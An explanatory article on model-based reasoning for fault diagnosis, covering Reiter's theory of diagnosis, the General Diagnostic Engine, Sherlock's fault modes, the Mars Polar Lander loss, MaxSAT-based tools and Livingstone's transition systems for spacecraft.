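# Model-based reasoning as a formal specification of intelligent behaviour, and its use in spacecraft and other critical systems

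## What model-based reasoning is and what it was meant to replace

Model-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses a description of how a machine's parts behave to work out what has gone wrong with the machine, and often what to do about it. The reasoning program is general, so it can serve a circuit board or a spacecraft once an engineer has described the parts. Davis and Hamscher begin *Model-Based Reasoning*, a survey of early work on troubleshooting, by remarking that anyone who wants to know why a device has failed should first know what it was meant to do. In their account, the basic method is to predict the sensor readings, compare them with the actual readings, and use any difference to generate and test hypotheses about the fault. The field later expanded beyond fault-finding. In *Model-based diagnosis*, a conference tutorial, de Kleer (2008)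 also included choosing repair actions and generating embedded software automatically.

### A pair of headlights

Take the headlights of a car. A battery feeds a relay (a switch that an electric signal operates), and the relay feeds two bulbs. Each of the four is a component, a part of the machine that has its own model. At any moment a component is in one of finitely many modes, and each mode carries constraints, which are statements that must hold while the component is in that mode. A description of the headlights could be as short as this:

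| Component | Mode | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | charged | supply = live |
| | flat | supply = dead |
| | unknown | none |
| Relay | closed | line = supply |
| | open | line = dead |
| | stuck open | line = dead, and no command closes the relay |
| | unknown | none |
| Bulb (left and right) | working | lamp = on exactly when line = live |
| | burnt out | lamp = off |
| | unknown | none |

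The driver turns the switch, which commands the relay to close, and sees the right bulb lit and the left bulb dark. These are the observations, meaning values read from a sensor or otherwise measured. Suppose first that every component works. The charged battery makes the supply live, the closed relay makes the line to the bulbs live, and the left bulb must then be on. But it's off, so the three assumptions behind the prediction (battery charged, relay closed, left bulb working) form a conflict, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true given the observations.

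The program can identify which assumption to drop because the right bulb is lit. A working bulb lights only when the line is live, so if the right bulb is sound, current is reaching both bulbs and the left one has failed. Changing the left bulb's mode from "working" to "burnt out" makes the model consistent with the observations. That assignment of modes is a diagnosis, and no single fault in the battery, the relay or the right bulb would also be consistent with them.

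If both lamps are dark, more diagnoses are possible. The battery could be flat, a relay could be stuck open or, less plausibly, both bulbs could have burnt out. Suppose the car also has fog lamps, which draw on the same battery through their own relay. The model then provides an experiment, which is to switch on the fog lamps. If they light, the battery is not flat. If the goal is only for some lamp to light the road, switching on the fog lamps also serves as the repair.

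The engineer wrote ten mode descriptions, using the bulb's three for both bulbs, and these cover 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations of modes. Nobody had to write a rule such as "if the left bulb is dark and the right one is lit, change the left bulb". Adding the fog lamps raises the number of combinations to 3,888, but the engineer only has to specify how they are wired and needs no new mode descriptions.

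### Consistency and entailment

The table uses propositional logic over finite domains. Each variable takes one value from a fixed, finite list, basic statements have the form "variable = value", and the engineer combines them with "and", "or" and "not". The University of Washington lecture slide *Modeling the Plant* sorts the variables of the plant (the controlled machine) into groups. For the headlights, the modes are state variables, the driver's switch is a control variable, the lamps are observable variables, and the supply and the line are dependent variables, which nobody sets or sees directly. The slide also divides the values of a state variable into nominal values and failures.

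Finite domains keep the reasoning mechanical but limit how much detail the model can capture. The table cannot represent a corroded contact that leaves both bulbs glowing dimly, because its only values for a lamp are on and off. The engineer would have to add a value for "dim" and specify which modes produce it.

A set of statements is consistent if at least one assignment of values to the variables makes all of them true. To diagnose a fault, the program looks for component modes that are consistent with the model and the observations. The unknown mode lets it cover even failures that nobody foresaw. MIT's *Model Based Reasoning* (2006), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an adder that should receive 15 and 25 and put out 40, but whose output reads 35. One consistent diagnosis is that the adder is broken and turns 15 and 25 into 35. Another is that a multiplier upstream is broken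 and turns 5 and 3 into 10 instead of 15. The program finds such diagnoses by lifting the constraints on one component and checking whether the remaining constraints are consistent with the readings. This technique, called constraint suspension, needs no theory of how a component breaks.

Consistency is a weak test, though. In the headlight example, one lit lamp is also consistent with a flat battery and a right bulb in the unknown mode, because that mode places no constraints on the bulb, so it can glow without current. To rank this implausible diagnosis last, the program needs more information, such as probabilities for the modes or a constraint that forbids light without power.

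Entailment is stronger than consistency. The model and the current state estimate entail a statement if the statement is true in every assignment that makes both of them true. This holds exactly when the model, the state estimate and the negation of the statement are inconsistent together. A program can therefore use one procedure to check both consistency and entailment.

In *Model-Based Programming of Intelligent Embedded Systems and Robotic Space Explorers* (2003), Williams, Ingham and colleagues pointed out that failing to entail a statement differs from entailing its negation. If the estimate puts the left bulb in the unknown mode, the model entails neither "left lamp = on" nor "left lamp = off". A controller that inferred the lamp was off because it could not prove the lamp was on would be drawing a conclusion the model does not support.

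### Fault rules and the people behind them

The older way for software to handle failures is a list of fault rules, each of which maps an anticipated symptom to a response. For example, if the left lamp is dark and the right lamp is lit, the software reports that the left bulb has failed. For a system as small as a pair of headlights, this is probably a better method than model-based reasoning. Rules run fast, a reviewer can read them one at a time, and working spacecraft have relied on them.

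Rules are hard to write for large systems because the programmer must anticipate what to do for every combination of events in the system and its surroundings, and the number of combinations explodes as the system grows (Pecheur, *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*). A rule also leaves out the knowledge that justifies it. The rule about the left lamp is sound only because both bulbs hang on the same line, which the rule never mentions. If each bulb were given its own relay, the rule would be wrong, and the next engineer could not tell from its wording. Davis, Shrobe and colleagues (1982), in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, similarly criticised troubleshooting methods with built-in, unstated assumptions about what can fail. They wanted fault models to be explicit, separate from the troubleshooting procedure, and retractable when the evidence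 contradicts them.

People handled the situations that the rules didn't cover. Williams and colleagues credit large software teams, and the many operators who dealt with unforeseen circumstances as they arose, for the robustness of billion-dollar missions such as the Galileo probe to Jupiter. This approach is expensive, and distance limits how quickly operators can respond. Pecheur notes that a signal from Earth can take 20 minutes to reach Mars. Model-based reasoning was meant to take over some of the work of both operators and programmers.

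Model-based reasoning makes testing harder. A conventional controller consists mostly of fixed sequences that operators trigger, and testers can run each one and check the result. A program that derives its own responses implicitly has a response to every combination of events, and Pecheur concedes that a test suite can exercise only a very small part of them. Building the model is also difficult. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, every simplifying assumption risks missing a fault, but too few assumptions leave the program with too much ambiguity. The slides compare an engineer, who probes a broken circuit board half a dozen times and replaces the right chip after ten minutes, with a model-based program that spends a day simulating how the board should have behaved.

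A policy learned from data, for instance by a neural network, differs from both methods because nobody writes down the responses or the behaviour of the parts. Pecheur considered it problematic to verify such systems in advance if they keep changing their behaviour in service.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. Williams and colleagues use the leading hypothesis about its loss as their main argument for reasoning from models. The lander had magnetic sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, high above the ground, the jolt probably produced a noise spike in the sensors, and the software stored it. At about 40 m the software began checking the stored value, treated it as a touchdown and shut down the engines. They argue that a human pilot would have seen an altitude of 40 m and, a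 split second later, a signal of ground contact. The pilot would have concluded that a sensor had probably failed, and would have kept the engines running while looking for more evidence.

The accident investigation bears out the mechanism. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), which a review board wrote for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, names premature engine shutdown as the most probable cause and expresses little doubt about it. It remains a hypothesis. The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so no flight data support the finding, and the board rated six other failure modes as plausible, among them a landing site too rough to survive and a loss of control through shifting propellant. (The board also describes the altimeter as a radar; Williams and colleagues call it a laser.)

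According to the JPL board's reconstruction of the code, the software read each leg sensor 100 times a second and set a touchdown flag after two positive readings in a row. In leg tests, the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to set the flag. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 m. At 40 m, the software ran a health check that marked a sensor as failed if it was reporting contact. This was a sensible fault rule for a sensor stuck in the "on" position, but the false signal had ended long before the check. The sensor therefore passed, while the flag from 1,500 m was still set, and all the conditions for engine shutdown were met. The board traced the flaw to one missing line that would have reset the flag, which the project for the next lander had already added. Without thrust, the lander would have hit the ground at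 about 22 metres per second, compared with a design speed of 2.4.

To prevent this, a model would have had to relate the sensor readings to the altitude. If the radar works, the altitude is what the radar reports. If a leg sensor works and reports contact, the leg is on the ground and the altitude is zero. With readings of 40 m and "contact", the assumptions that the radar works and that the leg sensor works form a conflict. The engineer need not have predicted the spike, since an unknown mode for the leg sensor would cover it. But the conflict doesn't show which instrument is wrong. To determine that, the program would need more evidence, such as the lack of a contact signal from another leg or the readings of the inertial sensors. It would also need to carry the altitude forward in time, because the radar could not work below about 40 m. And it would need to be quick, because the engines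 had to stop within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown or the lander might tip over. That leaves little time to gather more information as the pilot does.

The history of the error only partly supports the argument for models. Williams and colleagues blame a small software team's inability to think through the many possible interactions between software and hardware. But a leg test had already revealed the spike on 16 June 1997, two weeks before the review of the touchdown code, and the engineer responsible for the sensor did not attend the code reviews. The system requirements did forbid any use of the sensor data before the final metres of the descent, but the team left this restriction out of the software requirements. Better communication, or a single test with a realistic spike, would have caught the problem. A model would have helped only if somebody had included the link between altitude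 and ground contact in it.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's account of the software reassured them. They anticipated the fault but not how the code would respond to it. A model-based program traces such consequences through sensors and software mechanically. Whether one would have saved the lander is conjecture, since the comparison with the pilot is a thought experiment.

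### From circuit boards to spacecraft

The field began with digital circuits, the subject of the 1982 work by Davis and colleagues. Five years later, in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) judged that researchers knew how to generate and test fault hypotheses for simple static devices. They considered the problem unsolved for devices that were complex or changed over time, and for components that failed in ways that programs of the time did not hypothesise. In the same year Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published general theories of diagnosis. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, presented Livingstone, a program for machines that change as they run. It made its deductions inside the control loop, between sensing and response. Livingstone flew in May 1999 as part of the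 Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a few days. By 2003 Williams and colleagues had added a programming language in which the engineer specifies the states the machine should pass through and the reasoning program finds the commands to reach them.

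## Finding faults from a description of correct behaviour

The headlight example has only four components, so anyone can find the faulty one by trying the possibilities in turn. A program that does this for any machine needs a definition of a diagnosis and a method for finding every one. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) provides both for the case where the engineer describes only how the parts behave when they work. Reiter contrasted this approach with diagnosis from experience, as in the medical program MYCIN, which relied on experts' rules of thumb rather than a description of the underlying system.

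### Reiter's definitions

Reiter's theory takes a list of the parts that could fail (COMPONENTS) and a system description (SD), which is a set of logical sentences about how those parts behave and connect. The observations (OBS) are also logical sentences, such as "the output of the first adder is 10".

The sentences in SD use a special predicate, AB, which stands for "abnormal". For a multiplier, the sentence is:

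> If m is a multiplier and not AB(m), then output(m) = first input(m) × second input(m).

Nothing follows from this about an abnormal multiplier, which therefore behaves like a component in the unknown mode.

To detect a fault, the program assumes "not AB(c)" for every component c and checks whether these assumptions are consistent with SD and OBS. If not, at least one of them is false. Dropping them all restores consistency (unless SD and OBS already contradict each other), but "everything is broken" is no help to a mechanic. Reiter therefore required the set of suspects to be minimal. A diagnosis, in his sense, is a minimal set Δ of components for which the following is consistent:

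> SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {not AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS but not in Δ}

"Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would also restore consistency. One minimal diagnosis can have more members than another. Other authors use "diagnosis" or "candidate" for any set that restores consistency, so "minimal diagnoses" is a clearer name for Reiter's sets.

Reiter defines a conflict as a set of components that cannot all be working normally. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set in the collection. His main theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

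To prove this, first suppose Δ has no member in some conflict. Then every component in that conflict still counts as normal, and the contradiction remains. Now suppose Δ has a member in every conflict. The components outside Δ cannot form a conflict, because Δ would have no member in it, so the program can consistently assume that they all work. Adding components to a conflict always produces another conflict, so the program needs only the minimal ones.

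The theory works in any logic with two truth values and the usual "and", "or" and "not". In full first-order logic, no program can decide consistency in every case, so Reiter put the word "algorithm" in scare quotes. A program can always decide it for Boolean circuits and for finite domains like those of the headlight model.

### Three multipliers and two adders

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presents the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) using a small arithmetic circuit that is the standard example in the field. The circuit has five inputs: A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Three multipliers (M1, M2, M3) feed two adders (A1, A2).

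| Component | Behaviour when working | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

A technician measures F = 10 and G = 12. The first output is wrong and the second is right.

The prediction F = 12 relies on M1, M2 and A1. Since F is 10, these three cannot all be working, and {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict.

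The other conflict comes from the output that looks correct. If M3 and A2 work, then Z = 6, and because G = 12, Y must be 12 − 6 = 6, whether or not M2 works. If M1 and A1 also work, F must be 6 + 6 = 12, which again contradicts the measurement. So {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict too. Here the program works backwards from A2's output to one of its inputs. A real adder cannot run in reverse, but the program can solve the adder's equation for any of its three values.

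GDE finds conflicts by storing each predicted value with the smallest sets of components the value depends on. After the two measurements, GDE holds the following records for the inner lines of the circuit.

| Line | Value | Components that must work |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | M1 |
| X | 4 | A1 and M2, or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y | 6 | M2, or A2 and M3 |
| Y | 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z | 6 | M3, or A2 and M2 |
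| Z | 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

With these records, GDE never repeats an inference, and it can look up what a new measurement would imply. For example, if X were measured as 6, both sets that support the prediction "X = 4" would become conflicts. If the inference procedure misses some predictions, GDE may miss conflicts and keep diagnoses it should have ruled out, but it never discards a diagnosis by mistake.

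The minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the two conflicts. A1 and M1 are each in both conflicts, so {A1} and {M1} are minimal diagnoses. M2 is only in the first, so a diagnosis containing it must also include a component from the second. Adding A1 or M1 would make M2 superfluous, which leaves {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. Both double faults require a coincidence. M2 must output 4 instead of 6, which explains F, and the second fault must add exactly the missing 2 before the signal reaches G.

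Five components have 32 subsets, and 27 of them restore consistency. The four minimal diagnoses represent all 27, because when the model describes only correct behaviour, any set that contains a diagnosis is also a diagnosis.

### The hitting-set tree

On a larger machine, computing every conflict in advance would be wasteful, since each one takes an expensive call to a theorem prover. Reiter's algorithm instead builds a tree and calls the prover only when a new node needs a label. For the circuit it could run like this:

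1. Assume that all five components work. The prover finds a contradiction and returns the conflict {A1, M1, M2}. This becomes the label of the root, with one branch for each member.
2. Follow the branch A1 by dropping the assumption that A1 works. The other four components are consistent with the measurements, so {A1} is a diagnosis and the branch ends.
3. Follow the branch M1. The remaining four are again consistent, and {M1} is a diagnosis.
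4. Follow the branch M2. The prover finds a contradiction among the other four and returns {A1, A2, M1, M3}. The node M2 gets this label and four branches of its own.
5. Close the branches M2–A1 and M2–M1 without calling the prover, because {A1} and {M1} are already diagnoses and any larger set containing them is not minimal.
6. Test the two branches that are left. Dropping M2 and A2 restores consistency, and so does dropping M2 and M3.

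This takes six calls to the prover. The tree grows level by level, so the search finds single faults before double faults, and a program can stop at the largest number of simultaneous faults its user considers plausible.

Reiter added another rule to save work. If the prover returns a conflict that is a proper subset of an earlier label, the earlier label was larger than necessary, so the algorithm cuts the branches for its extra members. He presented the resulting algorithm as proved correct, but *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson, 1989) showed that the rule can lose diagnoses.

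Their counterexample has the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, with minimal hitting sets {a, b} and {b, c}. The algorithm labels the root {a, b}. It follows branch a and then b to find the hitting set {a, b}. When it follows b and then a, it reaches the same set and closes the node as a duplicate. Later, deeper under branch a, the prover returns the conflict {b}. Since this is a proper subset of the root's label, the algorithm cuts branch a, which removes the only node that recorded the hitting set {a, b}.

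Greiner and colleagues replaced the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have several parents. The path b–a then leads to the existing node for {a, b}, which survives when the algorithm cuts the other path. They also stated explicitly that the algorithm must replace the larger label with the smaller one. Otherwise, with the conflicts {a, b}, {a} and {b}, it would cut both branches at the root and return nothing. The error only matters if the prover can return conflicts that are not minimal. GDE avoids it by computing minimal conflicts.

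### Choosing the next measurement

The four minimal diagnoses alone don't determine which part to replace, so de Kleer and Williams added probabilities. If each component is faulty with probability 0.01, independently of the others, then before any measurement the probability that only A1 is faulty is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The probability that only A2 and M2 are faulty is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.0001.

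The measurements rule out five of the 32 subsets, including the empty set, which initially had 95 per cent of the probability. The probabilities of the remaining 27 add up to about 0.0201. Dividing by this total gives {A1} and {M1} a probability of 0.478 each, and {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} about 0.005 each. The other 23 sets share the remaining 3 per cent or so. This calculation gives full credit to any diagnosis consistent with the measurements. A stricter version would give less credit to a diagnosis that does not predict the value the technician saw, but de Kleer and Williams found that this rarely affected the number of measurements required.

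The technician can now measure X, Y or Z. If only A1 is faulty, M1 works and X is 6. If only M1 is faulty, Y is 6 and X must be 10 − 6 = 4. Measuring X therefore distinguishes between the two main suspects. Y and Z are 6 in both cases, so measuring either would probably not change the diagnosis much.

GDE makes this comparison with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

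> H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each line x and each value v that it might have, GDE works out how the probabilities would shift. The expected entropy after measuring x is

> Hₑ(x) = Σᵥ P(x = v) × H(given x = v)

and the best measurement is the one that makes Hₑ smallest. In the circuit, the entropy before the next measurement is about 0.94, using natural logarithms. GDE reports its results as costs, where 1 means no expected reduction in entropy and 0 is ideal.

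| Line | Value if only A1 is faulty | Value if only M1 is faulty | Expected entropy | GDE's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The rule looks only one measurement ahead. Planning a whole sequence could occasionally save a measurement, but de Kleer and Williams thought it would take too much computation.

They worked this example through with a deliberately awkward fault, in which M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high. The technician measures X = 6, which rules out M1 as the only fault and raises the probability of {A1} to 0.942. Y is the best remaining measurement, but GDE gives it a score of 0.90, where lower is better, so it is expected to add little information. Measuring Y gives 4, which means that M2 and at least one other component are faulty. Measuring Z = 6 then raises the probability of {A2,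 M2} to 0.970.

De Kleer and Williams suggest 0.9 as a possible probability threshold for ending a diagnosis. In this case, a technician using it would have stopped after measuring X and replaced a working adder. The 0.942 probability that A1 was faulty was still correct given the assumed failure rates, since most circuits with those readings would have a bad A1. They recommend a higher threshold when a wrong repair would have serious consequences.

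A measurement can also produce new diagnoses. In Reiter's example, if Y were 5, all four minimal diagnoses would fail, because each predicts either 4 or 6. Four triple faults would replace them, each consisting of M2, one of A1 and M1, and one of A2 and M3. But Reiter proved that if every current diagnosis predicts whether a test will have a certain result, the test can remove single-fault diagnoses but cannot add any.

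Both theories depend on simplifications. GDE assumes that components fail independently and that their behaviour does not depend on time, which excludes intermittent faults and memory elements. Reiter's theory requires a fixed list of the components that might fail, so it cannot represent an accidental bridge between two wires unless it is on the list. Diagnosing faults that unfold over time requires a model of how the machine's modes change.

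### Bulbs that glow without power

The headlights illustrate another weakness of modelling only correct behaviour. Suppose the left bulb is dark and the right one is lit, and the program's model describes only how a working battery, relay and bulb behave. One conflict is {battery, relay, left bulb}. Another is {left bulb, right bulb}, because two working bulbs on the same line must be on or off together. The minimal hitting sets are {left bulb}, {battery, right bulb} and {relay, right bulb}.

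In the last two diagnoses, the right bulb glows without current, as in the earlier example with the unknown mode. If each part has a fault probability of 0.01, these diagnoses rank well below the single fault, but no lower than an ordinary pair of faults.

Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*, dealt with this by describing how components behave when they fail. Their system, GDE+, also checks whether a supposed fault would explain the observations, and can prove that a component is working. In the headlight example, suppose a faulty bulb is always burnt out and a burnt-out bulb is always dark. The right bulb is lit, so it must be working, which rules out the two absurd diagnoses.

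The proof depends on a complete list of faults. If bulbs can fail in a way that nobody described, the program may clear a faulty part. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, de Kleer and Williams therefore included an unknown mode for every component in their 1989 program, Sherlock, alongside other modes, and gave the modes prior probabilities. They did so because earlier programs that met an unforeseen fault either stopped or began to suggest useless measurements. They report that Struss argued against both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities.

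One worked example is a chain of three inverters, A, B and C, which should each turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The chain should output 1 when its input is 0, but the technician measures 0. With only a model of correct behaviour, all three inverters are equally suspect. If A and B usually fail with their output stuck at 1, and C with its output stuck at 0, the main suspects are B and C. A's output should be 1 in this test anyway, so its usual fault would not explain the reading. The best place to measure next is the line between B and C, which scores 0.31, compared with 0.72 for the line between A and B (lower is better).

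Sherlock updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. A diagnosis that predicts the observed value keeps its full weight, and one that contradicts it drops to zero. A diagnosis that does neither has its weight divided by the number of possible values, which is two in a digital circuit. If the technician now sets the input to 1 and sees the correct output of 0, no diagnosis is ruled out, but those with an unknown mode lose half their weight relative to the others because they did not predict the reading. "C stuck at 0" and "B stuck at 1" end up with probabilities of 0.45 each, "A stuck at 0" with 0.056, and the unknown mode of each inverter with 0.014. Sherlock therefore still considers unforeseen faults, but it needs stronger evidence to rank them first.

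Fault modes enlarge the search from 2ⁿ combinations to kⁿ, for n components with k modes each. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on arithmetic units of 400 gates with four modes per gate, which gives about 10²⁴⁰ combinations, compared with 10¹²⁰ for two modes. Minimal diagnoses no longer help much, because adding a fault with a specific behaviour to a diagnosis can make it inconsistent.

Sherlock considers the most probable diagnoses first. It usually keeps about five, ignores any that are less than a hundredth as likely as the best, and stops once those it has found account for three quarters of the total probability. The search uses an upper bound on each diagnosis's probability, so it finds the same leading diagnoses as an unrestricted search.

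### Consistency or explanation

Reiter's method and GDE are consistency-based, which means a diagnosis only has to avoid contradicting the observations. Abductive diagnosis is more demanding because the supposed faults, together with the model, must explain the observations by logically entailing them.

An early formal version is the set-covering model of Reggia, Nau and Wang, which Reiter discusses. It has a set of disorders, a set of possible manifestations and a record of which disorders can cause which manifestations. Given a patient's manifestations, the program looks for disorders that can together cause all of them. This suits medicine, where a doctor may know the symptoms of a disease without having anything like a circuit diagram of the healthy body.

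Strict abduction would find no diagnosis for the arithmetic circuit. The model describes only working adders and multipliers, so the statement that A1 is abnormal does not entail that F = 10. The engineer would have to add fault models, such as "the adder's output is 2 too low". Abduction would correctly reject the diagnosis that the battery is flat and the glowing bulb is faulty, because a flat battery and an unspecified fault in the bulb do not entail that it is lit. But it would also reject every other diagnosis that relies on an unknown mode to explain a reading, some of which will be correct.

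Collins (1994) saw the same trade-off in earlier work, which either depended on explicit fault models or tended to produce unintuitive results. His doctoral thesis tried to avoid it with a general theory of the physical domain, from which a program could model the broken device without a list of faults. Sherlock's weighting is a simpler compromise, since it gives more weight to a diagnosis that predicts an observation but does not rule out one that fails to. The weighting seems the safer choice for a machine that may fail in ways nobody has listed, if the engineer can supply reasonable prior probabilities.

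### How the work grows with the machine

In the worst case, the number of minimal diagnoses grows exponentially with the number of components, so no algorithm can list them all quickly. Suppose that 40 components form 20 separate pairs, and that each pair is a conflict. Every way of picking one component from each pair is then a minimal diagnosis, so there are 2²⁰, or more than a million.

Finding a single smallest diagnosis is also hard. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a collection of sets has a hitting set of a given size is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems in less than exponential time in the worst case. Checking whether a propositional model is consistent is NP-complete too, and a diagnostic program has to do it many times.

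Finding one minimal diagnosis, not necessarily the smallest, takes far fewer checks if the model covers only correct behaviour. The program starts by assuming every component is abnormal, then tries assuming each one is normal in turn and keeps each change that preserves consistency. This takes n checks for n components.

Real machines also tend to be easier to diagnose than the worst case. De Kleer and Williams observed that one, two or three faulty components can usually explain the symptoms, so the computation GDE needed tended to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults. They still expected very large devices to need other techniques, such as grouping components into modules and looking inside a module only when it is suspected of being faulty.

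Many current programs use a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver for the search. The solver must satisfy every hard statement and as many soft statements as possible. For diagnosis, the model and the observations are hard statements, and each component has a soft statement that says "this component works". In the arithmetic circuit, the best solution leaves one soft statement false, either for A1 or for M1. The minimal diagnoses, which also include {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}, correspond to the minimal sets of soft statements that the solver must drop to satisfy all the others.

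*Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to find faults in C programs and Boolean circuits. Each program statement or logic gate is a component, and each failed test is an observation. The paper's tool, CFaults, puts all the failed tests into a single MaxSAT problem, whereas earlier tools diagnosed each test separately and then combined the results.

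The difference matters when there are several faults. One example is a short program that should print the largest of three numbers but has errors in three conditions. BugAssist, which ranks diagnoses by how many failed tests they appear in, identified two other lines as faulty. SNIPER, which combines the diagnoses from each test in every possible way, found the three faulty lines but also listed more than a thousand redundant diagnoses.

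On one industrial benchmark and a collection of nearly 1,500 programming exercises, CFaults located faults in 31 per cent more programs than BugAssist, 36 per cent more than SNIPER and 15 per cent more than hitting set dualisation (HSD). HSD computes hitting sets of the conflicts and checks each of them against every observation. *CFaults* (2024), the conference paper behind the tool, pointed out that HSD therefore needs at least as many solver calls per hitting set as there are observations.

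The ranking changed on ISCAS85, a standard set of Boolean circuits, where CFaults was generally slower than HSD and located faults in 6 per cent fewer circuits. Orvalho and colleagues were testing their own tool and had to adapt HSD to C programs themselves, so HSD's weaker results on software are less informative than its lead on circuits, which it was designed for. The results suggest that no single algorithm is best for every kind of model. Researchers are also still working on the hitting-set step by itself. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025), for example, presents a tool that uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming.

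### Faults that repeat or come in a particular order

In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis is a set, so a component is either in it or not, which is too coarse for some problems. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) gives the example of an employment database in which a worker starts a job, leaves it, has the same job converted to a different type of contract, and leaves it again. The last two entries are impossible because the job had already ended. One minimal correction is to replace the conversion with a new start at the same employer. A longer record might contain the same kind of error several times, and the diagnosis would have to count them.

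The order of alarms matters in a power grid. When a circuit breaker opens, the voltage on its line may drop, so the opening can explain the drop. If a diagnosis lists both events as unexplained, with the breaker opening first, the model and the observations were not enough to show that the open breaker had isolated the line. This does not follow if the voltage drop comes first.

Grastien and colleagues let the engineer choose the space of hypotheses, which can consist of sets of faults, sets with repetition, or sequences. The engineer also defines which hypotheses are preferable, for example those with fewer faults. A candidate is a hypothesis consistent with the model and the observations, and the minimal diagnosis is the set of most preferred candidates. Reiter's theory is the special case in which hypotheses are sets of faulty components and smaller sets are preferable.

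In the arithmetic circuit, the conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules out every hypothesis in which all three components work. The general theory also broadens the definition of a conflict, to a collection of properties that no candidate can have all at once. For sequences, one property could be that one fault occurs before another. At least one property in each conflict must be false, and the program uses this to skip whole regions of the search space, as Reiter's algorithm does with sets.

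This generality means that a careless search might never end, because a finite machine has finitely many sets of faults but infinitely many sequences of them. Grastien and colleagues give conditions under which their algorithms are certain to stop. Some test the most preferred hypotheses first, while others start with any candidate and improve it until they prove that no better one exists.

They tested two versions on alarm logs from power systems and on records of business processes. The version based on a satisfiability solver solved most of the problems and clearly outperformed earlier algorithms designed for such systems, solving some cases that those algorithms could not. The older methods reconstruct every sequence of events that could have produced the observations, while the new method only tests hypotheses about faults.

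Faults with continuous values remain difficult to diagnose. In Adapt, an electrical system used as a benchmark in diagnostic competitions, a sensor's reading can drift from the true value at a constant rate. A program can treat "drifting" as another fault mode, but if the diagnosis must include the rate of drift, which can be any real number, there may be no finite set of most preferred candidates to return.

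## Estimating the hidden state of a machine as it changes

A spacecraft keeps changing while a program diagnoses it, unlike the circuit of adders and multipliers, which stays the same while a technician probes it. The spacecraft's computer opens valves, switches heaters on and resets devices that have stopped responding, and a new fault can appear between one sensor reading and the next. If nothing flows through a valve, that is correct before the command to open it and a symptom of a fault afterwards. To tell these cases apart, a program needs the commands and the components' earlier modes as well as the current readings.

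The smallest change to circuit diagnosis is to let the commands determine what counts as correct. The University of Washington lecture slide *Mode identification via Consistency-based diagnosis* describes a version in which each component is either in the nominal mode that the computer last commanded or in one of its failure modes, and the program looks for a combination of modes consistent with the observations. This is enough if every command reaches its target. On a spacecraft, most commands pass through other devices, which may be switched off or broken, so a healthy valve can be closed even though the computer has told it to open. The method also doesn't use earlier readings, so a valve that jammed permanently a minute ago could count as healthy again as soon as the current readings allow it.

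### Livingstone's transition systems

Livingstone describes every part of a machine, whether hardware or software, as a transition system. In Williams and Nayak's definition, a transition system consists of:

- a finite set of state variables, each with a finite list of values (here the term covers commands and outputs as well as modes);
- the feasible states, which are the combinations of values that can occur together;
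- a finite set of transitions, each of which maps a feasible state to the set of states that may come next.

At every step, each component takes either its single nominal transition or one of its failure transitions. A repair is a nominal transition that leads out of a failure mode, such as a successful reset. A trajectory is a sequence of feasible states in which some transition leads from each state to the next.

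Williams and Nayak's example is a valve driver, an electronic unit that passes commands on to a valve. It has three variables. Its mode is on, off, resettable or failed. The incoming command, cmdin, is on, off, reset, open, close or none, and the outgoing command, cmdout, is open, close or none. Two constraints define the feasible states:

- If the mode is on, cmdout repeats an incoming "open" or "close" and is otherwise none.
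- If the mode is off, cmdout is none.

The nominal transition is a list of rules about the next mode.

| Mode now | cmdin now | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| on or off | off | off |
| on or off | on | on |
| any except failed | reset | on |
| resettable | anything except reset | resettable |
| failed | anything | failed |

A failure transition leads from any mode to "failed". The model must include a second failure transition, to "resettable", for the driver ever to enter that mode.

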